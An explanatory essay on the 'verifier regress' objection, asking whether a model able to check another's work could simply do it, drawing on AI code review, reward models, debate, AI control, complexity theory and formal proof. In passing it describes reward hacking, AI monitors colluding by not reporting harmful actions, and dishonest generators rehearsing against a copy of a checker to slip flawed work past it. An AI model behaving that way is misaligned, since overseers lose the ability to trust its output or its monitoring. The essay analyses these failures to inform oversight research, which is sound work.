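# If a model can check another model's work, why not have it do the work? The verifier regress objection

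## The objection, premise by premise

AI developers often use one model to check another's work. The verifier regress objection holds that such checking cannot achieve what its users want. According to the objection, a checker good enough to catch a model's errors could do the work itself. A weaker checker makes errors of its own, so it needs a checker too, and that one needs another, without end. Critics raise versions of this argument against many methods that researchers hope will make AI systems safe or reliable.

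Software gives a plain case. A programmer asks a model for a change to a program. The model writes the code, and before anyone adds it to the product a second model reads it, perhaps runs it, and comments on the bugs it finds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI does this with its coding system Codex. An automated reviewer reads every change that anyone proposes inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Other companies have similar habits. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.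 (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

When the AI company Anthropic released its own code reviewer in March 2026, a sceptical developer asked, "Why didn't the AI write the correct code in the first place?" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *Anthropic launches AI code review agents that scan pull requests for bugs*). *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already asked the same question about a model that can correct itself: "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" The paper called this a paradox and went on to test whether models can correct themselves at all.

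It is not a paradox in every case. An author who finds a misprint in their own proofs could spell the word all along. But the question does have an argument behind it, and the argument is easier to judge once its steps are apart. Call the model or program that produces the work the generator, and whatever judges that work the checker. (Papers also call the checker a verifier, validator or evaluator.)

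### Two arguments

People tend to run two arguments together here. One concludes that a good checker makes the generator redundant:

- **R1.** To catch an error, a checker must be able to tell what is right.
- **R2.** Whatever can tell what is right can produce it.
- **R3.** So a checker good enough to catch the generator's errors could replace the generator.

R3 is the redundancy claim. The other argument concerns checkers that fall short of that standard, and it ends in the regress claim, S3:

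- **S1.** A lesser checker makes errors.
- **S2.** Finding its errors takes another checker, of which the same is true.
- **S3.** So the chain of checks never ends, or it ends in something that nobody has checked.

The redundancy argument owes much of its appeal to an ambiguity in the phrase "tell what is right". The phrase can mean stating the right answer unprompted. On that reading R2 is trivially true, but R1 is false. A reviewer who runs a payroll program and sees a negative salary knows that the program is wrong without knowing what the salary should be. The phrase can also mean recognising a right answer on seeing one. R1 is then much more plausible, at least for a very good checker, since a checker that rejects every wrong output and approves every right one does recognise right outputs. But R2 now means that a model that can recognise a right answer can also produce one, and nothing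 in the argument so far supports that. The argument must use one meaning throughout, and only the second keeps R1 plausible, so the argument depends on defending R2 on that reading.

R2 does hold in some cases. For a yes-or-no question, a checker that can reliably reject the wrong answer has thereby found the right one. Another case comes from some earlier experiments on self-correction, in which researchers used an answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues objected that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them. This objection is R3 in its purest form, and it is hard to dispute when the checker has an answer key. A code reviewer has no answer key, only the proposed program, the surrounding code and some description of what the programmer wanted.

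S1 is close to a definition, so the regress argument depends mainly on S2, which describes a familiar problem. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer's comments, and that even they found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. More than once, she dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Checking the checker can therefore take as much skill as the original check, and sometimes more time.

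Companies already build such chains. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, a verification step filters out false alarms, and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. A person then decides whether to approve the change. That person is the stopping point, the link in the chain that everyone trusts without having another model check it. Anthropic introduced the system because its engineers were writing far more code than before and reviewers only skimmed many of the changes. The person at the end of the chain may also be short of time, and so have good reason to rely on the automated findings. Trębacz reported that some developers had begun to rely on the automated review as verification, with the risk that they take a clean result as proof that the code is safe.

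S2 applies to the standard of judgement as well as to the verdict. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) contrasts the checking of language models with older program verification, in which a person writes down what the program should do and a tool proves that it does. A language model may supply both the work and the statement of what counts as correct. Suppose the generator writes a function and its tests, and the checker runs the tests. A pass then shows that the function matches the generator's interpretation of the task. Yin calls the general problem "trust recursion" and argues that a second language model does not solve it, because its errors come from the same kind of source as the first model's. For Yin, the chain of checks must end in definitions or conventions, "never at a sibling generator". This conceptual argument probably overstates the case, since two models can share a training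 method and still fail on different problems. Experiments can measure how often they fail together.

Together, the two arguments form a dilemma. If the checker is good enough to catch the generator's errors, the redundancy claim applies, and one might as well use the checker to do the work. If it is not, the regress claim applies, and its approval does not establish that the work is correct. A developer who answers the regress claim by building a better checker comes closer to a checker that could replace the generator. A developer who answers the redundancy claim by defending the checker as small, cheap to run and incapable of the work itself seems to have conceded that it will miss errors.

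The dilemma assumes that "good enough" refers to a single scale, so that a system's skill at checking rises and falls with its skill at producing. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, is a counterexample. It rejects any code that breaks the rules of the programming language, yet it cannot write a program, and people rely on it without having a language model check it. But it catches only a narrow class of errors. No such tool exists for the errors that matter most in AI safety, so the question is how closely other checkers can resemble a compiler.

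### Ability, cost and trust

The two halves of the dilemma need different answers because R2 and S2 are claims about different things. R2 is about both ability, meaning what a system could do with unlimited time and computation, and resources, meaning the time, computation, money and human attention it needs. If only ability mattered, R2 would often be true, because a checker that recognises a correct program could go through all possible programs, shortest first, until it found one it approved. But the search would take far longer than its users' lifetimes, so the checker could not replace the generator in practice.

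Trębacz and colleagues defend their reviewer by arguing that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes only a few well-aimed guesses and tests. Their reviewer is the same model as the writer, so it can write code, and in that sense the redundancy claim is true of Codex. But the review can still add something, because if the reviewer had written the program instead, it would have been in the writer's position and liable to the writer's mistakes. Whether checking takes less work than doing depends on the task, despite the familiar saying that it always does.

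Cost also enters at the next link of the chain, because somebody has to read the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post those comments that score highest on this quantity:

$$pB - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, B is the damage that a correct comment prevents, V is the effort a person spends verifying the comment, and F is the harm a false alarm does. In an invented example, a comment would save ten hours of work if correct, takes one hour to verify, and wastes two more if wrong. With an 80% chance of being correct, it is worth 8 − 1 − 0.4 = 6.6 hours. With a 10% chance, it is worth 1 − 1 − 1.8 = −1.8 hours, and the reviewer would do better not to make the comment. The middle term, V, is the regress of S2 expressed as an amount of effort. A fallible checker can be well worth having as long as its findings take little effort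 to verify.

But the formula covers only the comments a reviewer makes, and S2 is mainly about the bugs a reviewer fails to mention. S2 concerns the grounds for trusting the checker's approval, which ability and speed do not provide. Suppose a customer writes dates with the day first, but the generator and the checker both assume that the month comes first. The checker is quick and highly capable, yet it approves the program. This is a false acceptance (a wrong output that the checker approves) caused by a shared error (a mistake that the generator and the checker both make). Giving the checker more time would not help, because it would spend that time confirming the same assumption.

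Trust can also fail in a worse way. Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody can assume that code-generating systems are "trustworthy or correct". An incorrect system makes mistakes, while an untrustworthy one may produce bad work on purpose or write code in a form its reviewer tends to pass. Trębacz and colleagues watch for the latter because the same model writes and reviews the code. The checker may also be untrustworthy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, warn of collusion, in which an AI monitor recognises a harmful action by another AI and does not report it. Such a monitor fails even though it has all the ability that R1 could require.

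So a proof that finding answers is harder than recognising them would refute R2 but not S2. Conversely, if a company found a checker that everyone had excellent reason to trust, the regress would stop there, but it would still be fair to ask why that checker should not do the work.

### What the main proposals must deny

Shah and colleagues present three of the best-known methods (reward models, critique and debate) as a sequence in which each is meant to fix a weakness of the one before. The sequence looks much like the regress in S2, and its defenders have to explain why it stops.

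A reward model scores a generator's outputs. Developers train it to predict which answers human raters prefer, then train the generator to earn higher scores. The reward model thus checks the generator, and its scores are based on the human ratings. Developers can also use a scorer without further training. *Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, describes the common "Best-of-N" method, in which a generator writes N candidate solutions, a checker ranks them, and the user keeps the best. Both uses depend on R2 being false, and Shah and colleagues reject R2 when they say that people find it somewhat easier, faster and cheaper to rate an answer than to write a good one. S1 becomes more dangerous in training, because a generator can learn to exploit the scorer's errors and raise its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

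Critique helps when an output is too long or difficult for a person to rate unaided. A model points out a possible flaw, and the person checks whether it is one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to verify all of it, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second model had marked as faulty. Relying on critique means rejecting R1, because the lawyer can see that those lines defeat the client's purpose without knowing how the whole contract ought to read. Critique offers less protection against flaws that the critic leaves out.

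Debate is a response to the problem that the critique may itself be mistaken. Two copies of a model argue before a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, and each tries to expose flaws in what the other has said. Supporters of debate accept S1, because the judge is fallible by design. They deny S2, because an equally capable opponent looks for the errors, so the judge does not need a stronger checker. According to Shah and colleagues, this works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one.

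Self-consistency has no separate checker. The user samples many answers to the same question from one model and takes the most common, so the answers serve as checks on one another. Anyone defending this method against the objection must deny R1, because counting votes requires no view about which answer is right. The method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones, so a mistake that most of the samples share will win the vote. Huang and colleagues liken "multi-agent debate" to this method. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model criticise one another's answers and try to agree. It differs from the kind of debate in the previous paragraph because there is no judge to persuade.

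AI control assumes that the generator may be trying to cause harm. Shah and colleagues compare such a model to an untrusted insider in a company. In their account, developers restrict what it can reach, log what it does and monitor it, with monitors that are cheap to run passing suspicious cases to more capable ones. In a common version, the monitor is a weaker model that developers have separate reasons to trust. Developers who rely on this version must reject R2, because they need the monitor to recognise sabotage in work that it could not do. They must also reject S2's claim that "the same is true" of the monitor. The weaker model will make mistakes, but if developers are right about it, those mistakes will not be deliberate. Developers can then estimate its error rate with ordinary tests, which a generator intent on deceiving them could learn to pass.

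## Recognising a right answer and finding one

According to R2, whatever can recognise a right answer can produce one. Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this claim since the early 1970s. They ask whether finding a solution can take a computer far more steps than checking a proposed one.

### Quick to check, slow to find

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, because a computer can look up all 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of people in a moment. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and even 10,000 users form more than 10^580 such groups.

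Problems of this kind make up the class NP. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, which computer scientists define as taking a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, a computer can check a solution to some NP problems quickly but can't find one quickly.

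This is close to a formal version of the dispute about R2. If R2 means that whenever a program can recognise right answers quickly, some program can find them quickly, then R2 is the statement that P = NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would refute it as a general principle, and there would be many exceptions. Fortnow says that tens of thousands of problems, including finding groups of friends and planning shortest tours, are equivalent, so a quick method for one would give a quick method for all.

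Nobody has yet proved P ≠ NP, although most computer scientists believe it (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026). AI has recently settled some related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow the search for solutions must be. This does not establish P = NP (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). In November models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the November one. He now expects a proof before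 long, though Fortnow does not expect to live to see one.

A proof would tell us only a limited amount about AI, because P and NP are defined by how the work grows in the worst cases as problems get larger, while a developer cares about particular tasks of a particular size. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks do well on every problem that people care about. P = NP could also be true with an algorithm too slow to use. So P ≠ NP would show that R2 is not a law, but a critic could still say that R2 holds for reviewing payroll programs. NP also includes only problems that have a quick, reliable check.

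### Guess and check

R2 does contain a truth, as the search through all possible programs suggested: any checker becomes a generator if one feeds it guesses until it approves one. The cost is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, with each guess independent of the others, and let E be the expected number of tries. The first try always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the searcher exactly where they started. So

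$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

If p is 1/1,000, the search takes 1,000 tries on average. At one second per try, that is about 17 minutes, and the chance of needing more than 5,000 tries is below 1%. If p is 10^-30, the search takes 10^30 tries on average. A computer making a billion tries a second would need about 32 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

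Both cases use the same checker and differ only in the source of the guesses, so a good generator contributes a high p. Without the generator, the guesses have to come from somewhere else. OpenAI's code reviewer can produce plausible ones itself, but a compiler can't, which leaves only random text.

This calculation assumes a perfect checker, and with an imperfect one the redundancy claim does considerably worse. Suppose the checker approves every right answer but also approves a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it approves, the share that are right is

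$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%) and the generator is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), 99.9% of the approved answers are right, so the check cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.1%. If p = 1/1,000, only 9% of the approved answers are right. If p = 10^-30, almost everything the checker approves is wrong, and its false acceptance rate would have to be around 10^-30 for it to be useful.

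The comparison slightly understates the checker's ability, since random text is easier to reject than a skilled generator's mistakes, and f would probably fall as the guesses got worse. But f would have to fall enormously for blind search to work. "Good enough to catch the generator's errors" in R3 is therefore a much lower standard than "good enough to replace the generator". A checker that is excellent at reviewing a competent generator's work can still be far too unreliable to pick out a right answer from random guesses.

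### Judging unfinished answers

Guess and check is slow partly because the checker judges only finished answers. R2 very nearly holds if the checker can also judge unfinished answers, approving one exactly when some way of completing it is right.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and the answer is 500 tokens long. A simple program can then build the answer from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until the checker approves one, keeps that token, moves to the second position and does the same again. Each position takes at most 50,000 checks, so the whole answer takes at most

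$$500 \times 50{,}000 = 25{,}000{,}000$$

Suppose a checker can tell whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly. A simple program could then build a 500-token answer by trying each of about 50,000 possible tokens at each position. This would take up to 25 million checks, or about seven hours at a thousand checks a second. By comparison, there are roughly 10^2,349 different texts of 500 tokens. The program has no skill, so it seems fair to say that this checker can do the work.

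But such a checker is very different from one that recognises finished answers. In Sudoku, which Basu and Sabin use to illustrate P versus NP, one checks a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A half-filled grid may have no repeats and still be impossible to complete, and the usual way to find out is to try to solve it. In the Facebook problem, anyone can see whether ten people are all friends, but whether they belong to such a group of 300 depends on the whole network. A checker of unfinished answers therefore has to do most of the searching itself.

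(This is also why computer scientists can state P versus NP in terms of yes-or-no questions. A quick way to tell whether a solution exists would, for the hardest problems in NP, also give a quick way to find one, by the same step-by-step construction.)

R2 is therefore most plausible when people forget which kind of checker they are talking about. A mathematician can often recognise a correct proof without being able to tell whether a promising first page will lead to one. AI developers do try to build checkers that can judge partial work. Razin, Lin and colleagues note in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) that researchers have used reward models to score the intermediate steps of mathematical reasoning. The better such a model gets at judging every step, the closer it comes to being able to write the solution, and the more the redundancy claim applies to it.

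### Program checkers

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked how a user could trust a program's output without proving the program correct. Their answer was to attach a second program, a program checker, that judges one output at a time. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. The checker receives an input and a level of confidence to aim for, and it can run the program on any other inputs it needs. It has to meet two conditions:

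- If the program is right on every input, the checker approves with high probability.
- If the program's output on this input is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

When the program is right on this input but wrong on some others, either verdict is allowed.

The definition as it stands allows a trivial checker. Kompella and Adleman point out that one can always run a correct program for the same task and compare the outputs. This is the checker that the redundancy claim describes, since it recognises the right answer only by producing it. Blum and Kannan excluded it with a rule about time. Rubinfeld's *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (1996) states that the checker, not counting its calls to the program, must take less time than the fastest correct program known for the task. A checker that obeys this rule cannot be recomputing the answer on its own, because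 it would then be the fastest known program itself.

Rubinfeld presents the rule as a response to the worry that the checker may also be wrong. Requiring the checker to be "quantifiably different" from any program for the task makes it harder for both to contain the same mistake. Checkers are also often much simpler than the programs they check, so they are less likely to contain bugs. Neither point proves a checker correct, but both address the problem of similar language models making the same errors.

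In one of Rubinfeld's examples, a program receives a list of deposits and returns the balance after each one. The checker confirms that the first balance equals the first deposit, and that each balance plus the next deposit gives the next balance. With one processor for each entry, all these comparisons happen at once, so the check takes the same short time however long the list is. But Rubinfeld cites a proof that, with any reasonable number of processors, the time needed to compute the balances must grow with the length of the list. This gap between checking and doing is therefore proven without assuming P ≠ NP.

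Kompella and Adleman's own checker is cleverer. It checks modular exponentiation, a basic operation in cryptography, in which a program raises a number a to a power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. The checker relies on a rule from school algebra:

$$a^{b} \cdot a^{f} = a^{b+f}$$

The checker picks a random f, gets the program's outputs for the powers f and b + f, and tests whether the equation holds for the remainders. If the program is right for most powers but wrong for b, the equation will usually fail. The checker must first establish that the program is right for most powers, which it does in stages, testing small powers directly and then using them to test larger ones.

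The fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew for computing the answer took a number of multiplications proportional to log b, where b is the exponent, while the checker needs a number that grows roughly as log log b. For an exponent 2,048 binary digits long, those figures are about 2,048 and 11, leaving out constant factors. The checker repeats its tests many times, which could easily cancel the saving at that size, so its advantage is certain only for much larger exponents.

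The guarantee covers any program whose output for each input is fixed in advance, even one written to mislead the checker. The definition excludes programs that change their answers according to what the checker has already tried. Those need other methods, some of which extend to problems beyond NP. Wasserman and Blum (1997), in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, argued that developers should build program checkers into ordinary software. This is hard to do for AI because each task needs its own exploitable regularity, such as the rule for adding powers, and nobody has one for "write the change this customer wants".

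### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised the best-known check of this kind in the 1970s. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, because the result has a million entries and each one takes 1,000 multiplications.

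Suppose a program has multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, A and B, and returned C. Freivalds' check chooses a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones, each equally likely. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C multiplied by r. If C is right, the two columns always agree. Multiplying a table by a column takes a million multiplications, and one round of checking does this three times, so it takes about three million.

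A small example shows how an error can slip through:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. If the coin tosses give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the check rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the wrong entry is multiplied by zero.

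One round misses a wrong C at most half the time, however large the tables are and however few of the entries are wrong. Take a row of C with a wrong entry, and suppose every coin but the one for that entry's column has already landed. Changing the last coin from zero to one changes the discrepancy in that row by the size of the error, which is not zero. So at most one of the coin's two outcomes can make the discrepancy vanish. Each new round uses fresh coins, and after 20 rounds the chance of a false acceptance is at most

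$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the billion needed to recompute the product. The checker has to toss the coins after the program has returned C, because a program with access to r beforehand could return a wrong table that passes.

As with the negative salary in the payroll program, a failed check reveals that C is wrong without revealing the correct table.

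Checking a matrix product is easier than computing it, but for decades nobody could rule out a multiplication method almost as fast as the check. The check takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of rows. Methods faster than the schoolbook one were known, and many experts believed that multiplication could come arbitrarily close to n² too, which would largely remove the check's advantage for very large tables. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI's models found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, then proved that no method has a smaller exponent. The check's theoretical advantage therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/4), so tables with ten thousand times as many rows increase it only tenfold.

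### One network in both roles

A defender of R2 could accept all of this and reply that it concerns special-purpose algorithms. On this view, a neural network that has learned to recognise right answers must have learned something about what makes them right, which should help it produce them. Razin and colleagues examined a case where this reply looks especially strong, because the same network both judges answers and produces them.

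Most reward models are language models with an extra layer that outputs a score. Razin and colleagues call these explicit reward models. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for a response y to a prompt x comes from the probability that the network would write y:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability under the trained network, π_ref is the probability under the network before training, and β is a fixed positive number. To raise a response's score, training has to make the network more likely to write that response. This would seem to mean that the network can learn to check only by learning to generate. Other researchers had suggested that this is why implicit reward models often do worse than explicit ones.

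Razin and colleagues proved that it does not follow. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. A network can meet this standard, they showed, even if its total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The factor on the right does not grow with the size of the problem. If δ/β is 2.3, the factor is about 10. A network that started with a 10^-30 chance of writing a correct response could then become a flawless checker while its chance of writing one stayed at or below 10^-29, so guess and check would still take 10^29 tries or more. This is possible because the score depends on how far a response's probability has risen from its starting point, not on the probability itself.

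The theorem shows that such networks can exist, but not whether ordinary training ever produces one. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained networks to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a set of connected points that visit every point once. Checking a proposed trip is easy, but finding one is among the hardest problems in NP. Each training example had a set of connected points, an ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and an ordering that did not. The networks all started from Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

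On examples not seen in training, the implicit reward models scored the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues then had the implicit models generate cycles. The implicit models produced no correct ones, even for the sets of points they had trained on.

That is a clear counterexample to R2, in a network that uses all the same parameters for checking and generating. But the model is small and the task is artificial, so the gap may be much narrower in the strongest current models. A model that can write and run a search program could easily find the cycles in a small example.

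The 99.3% also falls short of the flawless checker in the theorem. Twenty points allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips if every pair of points is treated as connected. A checker that ranked even 0.7% of the wrong trips above a right one would put some 400 trillion wrong trips ahead of it. So although the network ranks the pairs in the experiment well, it could not find a cycle by scoring every possible trip and taking the best.

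### The Unique Games proof

Mathematics now has examples on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results that its models had produced, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and wrote that it used a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction unlike those that specialists had been using.

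The day after the release, apparently no human had understood the proof. There was still good reason to accept it, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core of the software does the final checking, which doesn't require understanding why anyone would take a given step.

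For proofs in its own language, Lean meets the demand in R1 about as fully as anything could. It accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones. R2 would then imply that Lean could have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which it plainly could not have. Lean has tools that fill in routine steps, but a person or a model has to supply anything deeper. Guessing proofs and checking them would not get far either, because an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^2,000 texts of only 1,000 characters, and important proofs are far longer. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines.

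Lean makes checking easy partly by making the generator do more. A proof written for Lean has to spell out every step in a form the software can process, including steps that a proof for human readers could leave for an expert to fill in. Once the generator has supplied such a proof, a simple checker is enough. Most of what people want from language models, such as advice or a research plan, can't be put in a comparable form.

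Lean also doesn't check that the formal statement matches the original theorem. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), observes that whoever translates a theorem into Lean may translate it wrongly, so that Lean verifies a proof of a different theorem. If one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, the risk is the same as when it writes both a function and its tests. Someone with expertise still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what mathematicians meant, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

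## Tasks that are harder to check than to do

People usually answer the redundancy claim with the general rule that checking is easier than doing. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, relies on this rule in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example is that confirming a bug is much easier for a person than finding it, which is the idea behind critique.

Checking work is usually easier than doing it, but there are exceptions. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

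The redundancy claim is true for the sum, because the obvious check is to add the numbers again. The essay and the diet are weaker exceptions than they look, because they are easy to produce only if they are allowed to be wrong. A writer who had to be sure of every statement would have to do the fact-checking too, and a nutritionist who had to supply a diet that works would need the same years of trials as someone checking it. A real exception would be a task where a right answer is easy to produce but hard to check.

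### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who know about P and NP are wrong to base on them the intuition that checking is easier than doing. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than doing among problems where checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

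His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. A checker must determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

Suppose a checker V could correctly determine from any program's code whether the program halts or runs forever. Someone could then write a program D that runs V on D's own code, then loops forever if V's verdict is "halts" and stops if it is "runs forever". V is wrong about D either way, so V cannot exist.

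Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe an AI model built on the same plan, which runs a proposed safety checker on its own code and misbehaves if the checker approves it. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an AI capable of running any program is aligned.

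But these theorems are about a checker that has to handle every possible program, and a particular program may be easy to check. For instance, a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts. Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always finishes, so its developers can run a judge on each output and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. The developers then don't have to certify the network in advance for all inputs, though writing the judge becomes the hard part.

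Developers who use a checker mostly want this kind of verdict, on a single output. The halting problem shows that no checker can be universal, which does not support R2. It is still a reason for caution, because a verdict on a single output can cover an enormous number of cases. Declaring one program secure, for example, means making a claim about every input that anyone might send it.

### Sending work back

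Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, answered Wentworth in the comments. Christiano thinks the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes mainly from ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People delegate work in situations like these all the time, so he considers such situations a better guide to delegating work to AI.

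He thinks the halting example compares an easy case of doing with a hard case of checking, and that one could make the same comparison with sand. Suppose the task is to make a pile more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile and be sure it qualifies, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means. Checking that someone has made a tall pile is still easier than making one, because the checker can respond to a borderline pile by asking for a taller one.

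The same response applies to programs. Suppose a customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halts only if it finds one. Christiano says the customer doesn't have to work out whether the axioms contain a contradiction and can just tell the programmer to try again.

This reply is good as long as the generator can do the task in a way the checker can follow. Otherwise the checker rejects correct work along with the bad. For instance, a mathematician who accepted only proofs they could follow would have had to reject OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

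The policy also assumes that work which is easy to follow is easy to check. *On the Relationship Between Code Verifiability and Understandability* (2023) tested something close to this on 211 snippets of Java code. It compared the number of warnings from four automatic verification tools with 20 measures of how well people had understood the code in earlier studies. The correlation was 0.23, which is in the direction that Christiano needs but small. (It concerns the tools' difficulties, and a human reviewer's may be different.)

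### A generator that aims to mislead

Wentworth replied that asking for another attempt looks much less promising when the generator is an adversary. An adversary searches for outputs that fool both the checker and the person who decides whether the work is clear enough to accept. It would submit a pile that looks like a comfortable 12 inches but has a bucket inside, rather than one that measures 6.0000001 inches.

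A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a checker approves 1% of flawed outputs. An honest generator that makes a mistake will get it past the checker one time in a hundred. Now suppose a dishonest generator can run a copy of the checker, or predict its verdicts. It can test 500 flawed outputs in private and submit one that passes. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

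$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

So an error rate that developers measured on honest mistakes may say almost nothing about dishonest ones.

Some checks are immune to this. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, a dishonest program gains nothing by rehearsing, because the checker tosses its coins only after the program has returned its answer. Lean comes close to this standard for proofs. According to a comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the software around Lean's core let a submitted file run arbitrary code, which could undermine the whole check. The commenter knew of no holes in the core, though, and thought that securing the rest needed only more effort.

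No general method exists for making checks this strong. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that models can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

The two men also disagreed about how reliable a checker has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He meant that a fair comparison has to hold doing and checking to the same standard, and Wentworth had raised it only for checking.

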